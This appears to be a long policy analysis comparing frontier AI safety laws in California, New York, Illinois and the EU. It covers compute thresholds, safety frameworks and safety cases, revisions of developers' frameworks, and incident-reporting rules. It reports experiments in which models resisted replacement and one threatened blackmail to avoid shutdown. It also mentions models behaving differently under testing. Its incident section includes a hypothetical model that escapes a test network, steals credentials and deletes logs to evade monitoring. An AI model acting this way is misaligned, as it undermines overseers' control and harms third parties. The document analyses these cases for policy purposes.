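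Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, suggests that California consider counting the computation used to train a teacher model towards the total for a student model distilled from it. Otherwise, he warns, a developer could train a large model and release only the smaller student. This worry is partly misplaced, because SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a frontier model, whether or not they release it. The developer would still be covered for training the teacher, although the duties for each new frontier model would not apply to the student. The larger gap is for a company that distils someone else's model. The European Commission chose to leave that gap open when it excluded parent models from the count.

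Curl raises a related problem with open-weight models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, and if it fine-tuned one for customer service, the two companies' combined computation might exceed 10^26. Because Airbnb's revenue is far above $500 million, it could then count as a large frontier developer. This is less likely than Curl suggests, because the statute requires a frontier developer to be someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computation to train the model. Read literally, this excludes a company that only adds a little training to another company's model. But it also excludes companies that build advanced products on open models, and Curl wants the law to be able to cover them. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training computation, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily calculate the total.

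Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending instead of a count of operations. It would cover developers that have spent more than $5 million on computation for a particular model and more than $100 million on computation for all their models over the previous 12 months. The $5 million figure is low enough to include a model like R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million, and the $100 million figure excludes small companies that make one expensive attempt. This is a reasonable response to cheap but capable models because it accounts for the many experiments that precede a successful final run. CSIS says an earlier Illinois bill, House Bill 3506, also had the $100 million annual test. Illinois then enacted SB 315 with California's figures instead.

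### Who can change the threshold

Everyone involved expected the thresholds to go out of date, but legislators gave officials less and less power to change them. According to the California Legislature, SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but it did not extend to developers that were poorly funded or well behind the frontier. If the attorney general found that such developers could create a substantial catastrophic risk, the remedy was a report to the legislature, which would have to pass a new statute to cover them. Newsom had raised this same case when he vetoed SB 1047.

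The September amendments removed the attorney general's power. The Department of Technology advises the legislature instead. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

The experts whom Newsom convened seem to have had some influence here. In a passage the Assembly committee quotes, their report compared thresholds by how early a developer can determine them, how easy they are to measure, and whether outsiders can verify them. Under the statute, the department must consider whether developers can know before training that the law covers them, how complex the determination is, and whether other parties can check it. These criteria are so similar that the statute's were probably borrowed from the report. The experts also wanted a way to replace the measure altogether, not just adjust its value. The department may recommend a replacement, but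 the statute's criteria favour computation over tests of ability, which are slower, more complicated and harder for outsiders to repeat.

The European Commission can, without new legislation, designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results, the size of the training data or the number of business users. A scientific panel can alert it to such models. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. This system is closer to Heim and Koessler's filter than California's is, because regulators can correct mistakes in either direction.

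### Cheaper methods and computation after training

The most common criticism of compute thresholds is that better methods will make computation a less reliable measure of ability. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that computation is expensive, so developers will try to use less of it whether or not a law gives them a reason to. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe several designs that reduce computation. One of them, Google DeepMind's Griffin, performed about as well as comparable standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

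Heim and Koessler answer that these efficiency gains arrive gradually and that legislators can lower the threshold in response. The largest developers also tend to use the gains to train stronger models, so a high threshold can still cover the leading companies even when it misses older abilities in models trained with less compute. That is enough if the law is meant to monitor the most advanced models, but it is less reassuring if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, because each gain in efficiency lets more developers below the threshold build models with that ability.

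Developers have also changed where they use computation. When legislators drafted the AI Act, the initial training run accounted for 90 to 99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Synthetic data and reasoning training now matter much more. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised lawmakers to count only the initial run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. The EU and California also included later training, which suits current practice better.

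Neither regime counts the computation a model uses to answer questions after release, so a developer can improve the answers by letting the model reason for longer without adding to its training total. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that a shift toward this approach could undermine frontier AI laws just as governments adopt them. Training thresholds still offer some protection, because a model usually needs a great deal of training before longer reasoning makes it dangerous. But they treat systems with the same training total alike, even though those systems can now differ considerably in what they can do.

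Companies might also stop just short of the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports this concern about both the computation and revenue tests, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that stopping early could leave a model more prone to errors. Neither source names a company that has done it. A leading developer would have to accept a weaker product to avoid what are mostly disclosure duties, which seems a poor trade. The incentive would be stronger if the threshold triggered audits or liability.

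### Newsom's objection to size

In his veto message, Newsom raised a different problem, the danger from smaller, specialised models. He also objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Cohere (2024), an AI company, had made a related criticism that July, arguing that no deployed model then met the executive order's threshold, so the rule was based on a belief about future models and did nothing about the risks of existing ones.

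Newsom's point about specialised models is a good one, and the executive order had partly addressed it with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. SB 53 has no equivalent and covers only models "designed for generality of output", so a model built solely to design proteins would fall outside the law at any size. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may also pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may be needed.

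Judging an AI system by its use works better for some harms than for others. Colorado's 2024 AI law takes this approach, covering systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A company deploying such a system knows what it is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know which of its users will ask for help with a cyberattack. By the time the use is clear, it may be too late to assess the risk.

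Removing the size test would also bring in many more companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply to Newsom, argues that this would be too burdensome to be practical and would punish start-ups. Heim and Koessler would use a computation threshold for only some harms, leaving discrimination, privacy and copyright to rules that apply whatever a model's size. That division seems right, but it works only if those other rules exist. California's threshold is therefore easier to defend as one part of a system than as the state's only protection against dangerous AI.

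### How many models and companies

Estimates of how many models exceed the thresholds differ widely, because many developers don't publish how much compute they use in training. CSIS, using Epoch AI's data for May 2026, counts three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. An older Epoch AI list, which runs only to about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25. It puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, and gives a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which CSIS leaves out. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often infers the total from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

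The disagreement weakens one argument for using computation to decide which developers are covered, that outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler had in mind checks by cloud providers, but the state laws place no duties on those companies. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers. When California dropped that requirement, it also lost a likely source of independent figures on computation.

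CSIS concludes that only OpenAI and xAI would meet both of SB 53's tests. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies would, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings also writes that no current model has reached 10^26 operations, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26. Brookings's company count is still more plausible than CSIS's for late 2026, given how quickly training runs have grown.

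In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations of training compute by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as its low and high scenarios. Its central projection for 2030 was over 200. If the threshold stays unchanged, it will eventually cover many models that are far from the frontier, while more efficient training methods let some capable models stay below it. The revenue test at least limits how many companies bear the heaviest duties.

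### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The definition of catastrophic risk determines what a covered developer has to assess. SB 1047 had a broad list of "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million in damage, and other grave harms to public safety. The 2025 bills were narrower, requiring at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from listed causes.

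SB 53's final text lowered the first figure to more than 50 people, although nearly all the other September amendments made the bill less demanding. New York adopted the same figure in its 2026 amendment, so the text Governor Hochul negotiated is broader on this point than the one the legislature had passed. Illinois and a pending Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, also use it.

The qualifications matter at least as much as the numbers. The harm must come from a single incident, so a model that helped thousands of criminals commit separate small frauds would not meet the test, however large the total loss. The model must also contribute materially to the harm. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from the federal government's lawful activity, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

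California also excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. This fits the expert report's advice to focus on marginal risk, but it could be generous to developers. A model may be dangerous because it gathers scattered public facts, explains them and corrects a user's mistakes. The exclusion could still apply if a regulator regarded the result as "substantially similar" to its sources.

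Loss of control is the newest of the listed causes, which also include weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes. CSIS identifies SB 53 as the first of the state bills to include it. Massachusetts, Illinois and New York then added it, New York only in its final amendment. The European code had included it since the first draft, so American legislators had a model available. But some of the same experts advised in both Europe and the US, and the idea could have reached legislators through them.

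The committee's analysis is clearer about legislators' reasons for the clause than about who wrote it. It describes experiments in which one model due for replacement copied its own code over its successor, and another threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It also quotes the expert report's warning that capable systems may learn to deceive the people overseeing them. The analysts acknowledged that experts disagreed about the risk and that the evidence was limited but growing.

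This definition covers loss of control only as a possible cause of catastrophe. A model that escaped its developer's control would count only if it posed a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to casualties or damage above the statutory minimum. The developer is the first to judge that risk, and after an escape it would have to predict the behaviour of a system it no longer controls.

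## The duty before release, from safety cases to published safety frameworks

After deciding which developers and harms a law covers, a drafter must decide what those developers have to do before they release a model. Some of the best-known AI researchers want developers to prepare a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The enacted state laws mainly require a safety framework instead, which describes a developer's general approach to assessing and limiting severe risks. Legislators in California and New York also voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the governors blocked both bans.

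### A short safety case

A safety case has four parts: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use online. The case aims to show that the probability of the system causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year. No safety record could establish that directly, because if such events happened at a constant rate, it would take about 30 million years without one to be 95% confident of the figure. The developer needs an indirect argument, and the sketch uses the simplest one, that the model is not capable enough to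 cause such harm even if it tries.

In one branch of that argument, the developer might claim that the chatbot cannot give a novice the help needed to make a biological weapon. The reasoning is that experts have identified the steps at which novices usually fail, and a model that cannot help with those steps does not make the weapon more likely. The evidence includes test results on each step and a report by outside specialists who tried to get dangerous help from the model. The sketch also leaves a margin for a year of better prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

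The claim could fail in several ways. A user might find a prompt that gets the model past a step it failed in testing, or the experts might have overlooked a route that needs less help. A thief who copied the weights could retrain the model and run it without the monitoring assumed in the safety case. The model might also recognise the tests and behave differently during them. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A good safety case has to explain why these failures are unlikely, while a developer that publishes only test scores can leave them out.

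### From nuclear plants to AI

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries adopted them after accidents, because companies that merely followed design rules had not always thought through the safety of the whole system. Nuclear, petrochemical and rail regulators now approve a safety case before they license a facility or operator. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective.

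In October 2023 two papers proposed putting a similar burden on AI developers. *Taking control* (2023) recommended prohibiting development above a threshold of computing power unless the developer produced affirmative evidence of safety, but acknowledged that AI experts did not know how to produce such evidence. Bengio and colleagues explicitly called for safety cases. They doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI systems on their own, so they argued that developers, who know their systems best, should carry the burden of proof. Governments would still set the acceptable level of risk, hire experts to check the arguments, and hold developers liable if their claims proved false.

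More detailed proposals followed in 2024. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, set out the kinds of argument a developer could use to show that a system is safe. *Affirmative safety*, from researchers at Berkeley and AI Governance & Safety Canada, proposed that developers also provide evidence about the company itself, such as its information security and its capacity to respond to emergencies. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their own frameworks.

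Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think the AI researchers borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Most AI safety cases concentrate on tests of a finished model. The danger is "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision the company has already made. A drafter who accepts this criticism would start the duty before training, as SB 1047 did.

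### Four strengths of duty

The weakest duty a drafter can impose on a company is to publish a safety framework. This gives outsiders information, but the company is free to ignore the framework. If the law also requires the company to follow it, officials can enforce what the company promised, though the company still chooses what to promise.

A duty to justify each release goes further, because a framework applies to a whole company, while a safety case applies to one system. Buhl and colleagues point out that a company cannot make a safety case just by showing that it followed its framework, but must also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, for example why a model just below the company's danger threshold is safe to release.

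The strongest of the four is a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Under such a ban, a company could break the law even if it followed every step of its framework.

The final text of the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) prohibited making a model available "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE bill as introduced, barred large developers from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Both bills also required a written safety protocol and appropriate safeguards.

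SB 53 imposes only the second strength of duty. The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and the security of its weights. The law sets no minimum standard for most of these, so a company that published a weak framework and followed it honestly would comply.

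*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which Americans for Responsible Innovation published while New York's ban was still in the bill, argued that the public needed recourse against companies that failed to protect it, and that RAISE would provide that recourse. California's legislators seem to have recognised the gap. Their findings in SB 53 state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the act imposes no duty to take such care.

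Illinois chose a duty of the same strength. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must create, implement, publish and annually update a safety framework. They must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new model. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the framework duty does not begin until January 2028.

The EU code is harder to classify. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must find a model's systemic risks acceptable before they proceed. The code therefore amounts to a duty to justify each release, combined with a ban on releasing models whose risks exceed the company's own limit.

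| Text | Publish a framework | Follow it | Justify each release | No release at unreasonable risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Yes | Yes | Partly: test records and a yearly statement | Yes | Vetoed September 2024 |
| RAISE Act, as introduced | Yes | Yes | Partly: test records | Yes | Ban deleted March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Yes | Yes | Partly, as in California | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
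| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Partly: summaries of risk assessments | No | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Partly: summaries of risk assessments | No | Framework duty from January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Sent to the AI Office | Yes | Yes | Only by the company's own limit | Voluntary; in use since 2025 |

Legislators adopted some parts of the safety case method, but the term "safety case" does not appear in SB 53's provisions on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents, in the safety duties of SB 1047, or anywhere in the RAISE bill as introduced. Summaries of the Illinois act and the amended RAISE Act also refer to frameworks.

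### How SB 1047's standard changed

Early versions of SB 1047 contained something closer to a safety case than the final text did. They allowed a developer to make what the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* calls a "positive safety determination" if it could show that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. A later version called this a "limited duty exemption", because a model that qualified was exempt from most of the bill's other requirements. Amendments recorded by the California Legislature then lowered the standard, so that a developer could "provide reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability instead of having to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one.

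The California Chamber of Commerce found a real flaw in SB 1047's exemption. Developers had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, but could not test it until afterward. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the Chamber's complaint of a "perpetual catch-22" in its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), and agreed that the timing was confusing. Its solution was to abolish the exemption, which made the bill stricter because every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks.

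The same amendments clarified the ban on release. Under the earlier wording, developers had to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, which the analysts thought might only require them to try not to release one. At that stage, a developer's protocol still had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk. By the final version, the protocol had to meet a duty of "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. A court would then ask whether the company had behaved sensibly, and the company would have to guarantee less about the model.

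Two of the final bill's other requirements resembled parts of a safety case. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Each year, a senior executive had to sign a statement to the attorney general assessing the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm, which came close to requiring the company to identify what would defeat its own argument. SB 53 has neither requirement.

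### New York's deleted ban

New York's ban lasted longer and was still in the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025. AGORA's summary of the signed act lists it. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* attributes the ban's removal to negotiations over her amendment. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), the Senate passed that amendment 58 to 1 and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. The ban was therefore on the statute book for just over three months.

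City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the entire bill with text nearly identical to SB 53, and that legislators at first refused. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened to veto the bill unless they accepted California's law in its place. Legislative leaders won some improvements to her offer, but not the ban. The final act requires developers to have a framework and review it at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

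The rewrite did broaden the act in one respect. Earlier language covered a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities were a "substantial factor" in causing it. The final version dropped both tests, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Developers must therefore plan for a wider range of harms, but the act no longer forbids them to release a model that makes such a harm unreasonably likely.

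### How close the required reports come to a safety case

Under the EU code, a company sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing a model. The report describes the company's risk analysis and safeguards, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For the analysis, the company uses tests of the model and other information to work out how harm could occur and estimate the risk.

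This process includes most of the parts of a safety case. The company has to show that the systemic risks are acceptable, with tests and estimates as evidence and a risk analysis connecting that evidence to the conclusion. Monitoring after release can reveal facts that undermine the original conclusion. But because each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, two developers with equally dangerous models could reach different decisions and both comply. The company has to submit the report but does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, whereas a nuclear operator needs its regulator to accept the safety case.

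California's transparency report contains much less. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and restrictions on use. The intended uses and restrictions roughly define a scope. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework.

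Those summaries provide evidence but no argument that the model is safe enough to release. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but sets no acceptable level of it, and a developer need not state that its model meets any level. A company could report worrying test results, describe its safeguards and release the model the same day without explaining why it considered the safeguards adequate. It may use an ordinary model card (the technical summary that developers often publish with a model) as its report. It may also redact trade secrets and security details if it gives its reason and keeps the full version for five years.

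One advantage of the California report over the European one is that anyone can read it. However, a developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others. For models it uses internally, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, normally every three months. A safety case can also cover internal use, which matters if the worry is that a model will escape its developer's control before release.

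### Why the stronger duties fell

Both bans passed both chambers of their legislatures and failed only when they reached the governor. The usual explanations for weaker laws therefore have to account for Newsom's and Hochul's decisions, since most legislators had already voted for a ban.

There is no agreed standard for how much evidence of safety is enough. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that methods for AI safety cases were at an early stage and that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. This is a good reason for legislators to hesitate before making release depend on a complete safety case. It explains less about the bans, because courts often decide without a numerical limit whether a risk was unreasonable. Newsom asked for rules grounded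 in evidence, but his main objections to SB 1047 concerned which models it covered and how it treated their ordinary uses.

A shortage of expert regulators could also explain the absence of a full justification duty. Each safety case needs its own review, and officials who depend on companies for technical knowledge may become too deferential. The European Union has a specialised AI Office, and its code has the strongest justification duty of the texts compared here. New York is evidence against this explanation, because the amendment that removed the ban also gave rulemaking power to a new state office, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A lack of expertise is also a poor reason to ask for no argument at all, since a government could begin, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, by collecting safety cases without any power to block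 a release, so that officials learn to read them.

Industry opposition is better documented. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047. City & State New York reports that powerful AI developers had obtained significant changes to SB 53 before Hochul used it as her opening offer. But trade groups also opposed the September 2025 version of SB 53, which Newsom signed, so their opposition alone does not explain why a framework duty became law and a ban did not.

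The difference was probably that leading companies already published frameworks. Those that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had promised to do so before the AI Action Summit of 2025. Four had published one by October 2024, a month after Newsom's veto, and twelve developers had by 2026. In SB 53's findings, the legislature called the practice an "industry best practice" and said a law was needed because not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. The findings are direct evidence of what legislators thought they were doing. Existing practice accounts well for the duty that California adopted, and by the time Hochul negotiated, she could offer that duty as an existing law. But the practice does not show that the frameworks were good enough to make a ban unnecessary.

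### What developers' frameworks promised by 2026

Much of what developers file under SB 53 is confidential, including the summaries of risks from internal use, but their safety frameworks are public. The references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) list version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework from July 2026, version 2.1 of Meta's from October 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's from April 2025. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks every year but to update them only "as appropriate", so an old framework is not necessarily a violation.

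*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on how these promises change. Zhu collected every public framework from the twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or how strongly it bound the company. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (about 75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The developers also added 173 new commitments.

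Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision. Eight of the pairs had such an account, with 392 material changes, counting additions. The accounts did not mention 118 of these at all. For another 134, they named the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. The two possible rates of "silent" change are:

Lenient rate = 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

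Strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 ≈ 64%

On the strict measure, companies did not mention about 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind once used doubling the pace of progress as an example in defining a threshold for AI-driven research. A later version removed the number, but the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI made its commitment to continue enabling external research and government access discretionary, and left this out of its list of changes. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

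Zhu was the only human coder, and language models checked the reliability of the codes. The models disagreed with the final codes most often about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Zhu stresses that silence does not prove that a company meant to hide anything. The study leaves out model cards, so it measures the promises in the frameworks but not the quality of the reports that accompany each release.

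These findings matter for SB 53 because its strongest duty is to follow a framework that the company itself can rewrite. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Read literally, this would let a company relax a threshold, release a model under the new one and publish the change afterwards. The justification must explain the change but need not list every altered commitment. The EU code requires a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, but a company can also meet that requirement in general terms.

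SB 53 has not yet made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, but eight pairs are too few to show that the law made things worse. The share of weakening changes was 78% before and 72% after, so there is no sign that companies weakened their promises faster once the promises became enforceable.

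Zhu recommends that laws require developers to list each material change and its direction. Developers could comply simply by publishing a marked-up copy of the old text, as Anthropic already does for many of its revisions, though not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Zhu traced one marked-up pair of versions. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but Anthropic's prose accounts did not identify two of them on the strict measure. Signatories of the EU code must already give the AI Office each new version within five business days, so the office's staff could make these comparisons without a change in the law.

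## Reporting incidents after release

Incident reports give officials a way to find out what a developer's models did, beyond what the developer expected when it wrote its safety framework. The drafter of an incident clause has to decide which events count, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts, who receives the report, and what becomes public. California, New York and Illinois now use almost word for word the same list of events, and differ mainly on when reports are due and who receives them.

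### Precedents in aviation and cybersecurity

NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and close calls from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. In 2020 the researcher Sean McGregor introduced the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and cited aviation's records as his model. Legislators also drew on cybersecurity law, where a 2022 federal statute sets a 72-hour limit for reporting attacks on critical infrastructure, counted from when a company reasonably believes a serious incident has occurred. SB 1047 would have given AI developers the same limit, counted the same way, and New York's RAISE Act used nearly identical wording.

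In a September 2025 analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection credited SB 53's incident-reporting provisions to the expert report that Newsom had commissioned. That report argued that a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting "maximally grows the evidence base". California accordingly lets any member of the public report an incident, though officials are required to review only the reports that developers send.

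The EU code gives companies more responsibility for finding incidents themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases for problems involving their models, and give users and other developers a clear way to report them.

### Events that count

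SB 53 changed most on this point. The committee's July 2025 analysis and its September one give the definition of a critical safety incident before and after the late amendments:

| Type of event | July 2025 version | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | Reportable if harm results | Reportable if harm results |
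| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Reportable, except in a test meant to provoke this | Same exception, and the event must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat California's final list.

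A loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 casualties. Financial loss alone does not make a loss of control reportable. If an escaped model took $900 million from bank accounts and injured nobody, its developer would have no loss-of-control incident to report, and the loss would also fall short of the $1 billion needed for a catastrophe.

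The rule on stolen weights is harder to defend. A thief may take months to use the model, and the developer may never learn of an injury or be able to trace it to the theft. By the time the theft meets the definition, officials have missed the period when a warning would have been most useful.

The EU's AI Act uses a wider definition, which covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague or undefined. It is harder for a developer in Europe to decide how much property damage is "serious" than for one in California to tell whether anyone has been injured.

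### When the clock starts and who receives the report

The four regimes set these main terms:

| Regime | Clock starts when the developer | Time allowed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
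| Illinois, SB 315 | Has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU Code of Practice | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | EU AI Office |

The Illinois act sets a deadline of 72 hours, though some summaries give it as 15 days. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor proposed California's 15-day deadline and wanted to require reports only of incidents that had definitely happened. Legislative leaders restored both the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report on a reasonable belief.

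When the reporting period starts can matter more than how many days it lasts. California's law, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts from "discovering" an incident and does not define the word in its reporting section. A company could argue that it has discovered nothing until its investigation ends. New York's and Illinois's wording makes that argument much harder, because the period can start while engineers are still working out what went wrong.

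All three states shorten the period to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. California's committee gave the example of a company that finds its model has helped someone develop a biological weapon. Read literally, though, the rule covers only critical safety incidents, and most kinds require that harm has already occurred. The statute may therefore not require a company to report a weapon that nobody has yet released, though the company would surely call the police anyway.

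The code gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Allowing more time for a death than for a breach or an infrastructure failure makes sense if the purpose is to warn others, since a stolen model or a failing power grid can do further damage within days.

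The AI Act has a separate timetable for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems must report to national authorities within two, ten or 15 days, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. A company that builds a general-purpose model and also sells a high-risk product based on it could therefore owe two reports on one event.

American developers need only report the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. They may amend the report later but do not have to, so an agency could receive a report on time and never learn the cause. Signatories of the European code describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm and the root cause. They send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

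The choice of recipient also affects how candid a company will be. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have had companies report to the attorney general, who enforces the law, but under the final text they report to an emergency office that may pass the reports on. Illinois requires companies to report to both, and no clause stops its attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* whether this will hold in practice.

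Every frontier developer in the three states has to report, but only the large ones risk a civil penalty for failing to.

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), New York, like California, may accept federal rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict, but developers would still have to send the state a copy of every report they file with the federal government. California's law has no such condition, so its emergency office could stop learning of incidents altogether.

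### Stolen credentials under each regime

Suppose a developer tests the hacking skills of a model it has already released. On 1 March 2027 the model escapes the closed test network, copies an outside software company's login credentials, and uses them to read customer records. It also deletes the log entries that would have shown this. By evening the engineers are fairly sure what happened, and they confirm it on 12 March. Nobody is hurt, but the software company spends $200,000 on repairs.

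Three of the four American categories clearly do not apply, because the model took credentials rather than weights, nobody was injured, and the cost is far below $1 billion. The fourth is deception. The model tried to defeat the developer's monitoring by deleting the logs, but the company could say that this happened in a test designed to provoke bad behaviour. An official could answer that the engineers were testing whether the model would hack, not whether it would hide its actions from them. Even if the official is right, the event is reportable only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company makes that judgment first. It could decide in good faith that it has nothing to report in any of the three states.

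If it decides otherwise, the company must notify New York's financial services office and both Illinois recipients by the evening of 4 March. It must notify California's emergency office by 16 March if the incident counts as discovered on the first day, or by 27 March if it counts as discovered only when confirmed.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would much more clearly have required the company to report the event to the attorney general, because the company lost control of a model and the model caused financial damage. The RAISE Act as legislators passed it in June 2025 might also have covered the event. That version covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if the episode gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

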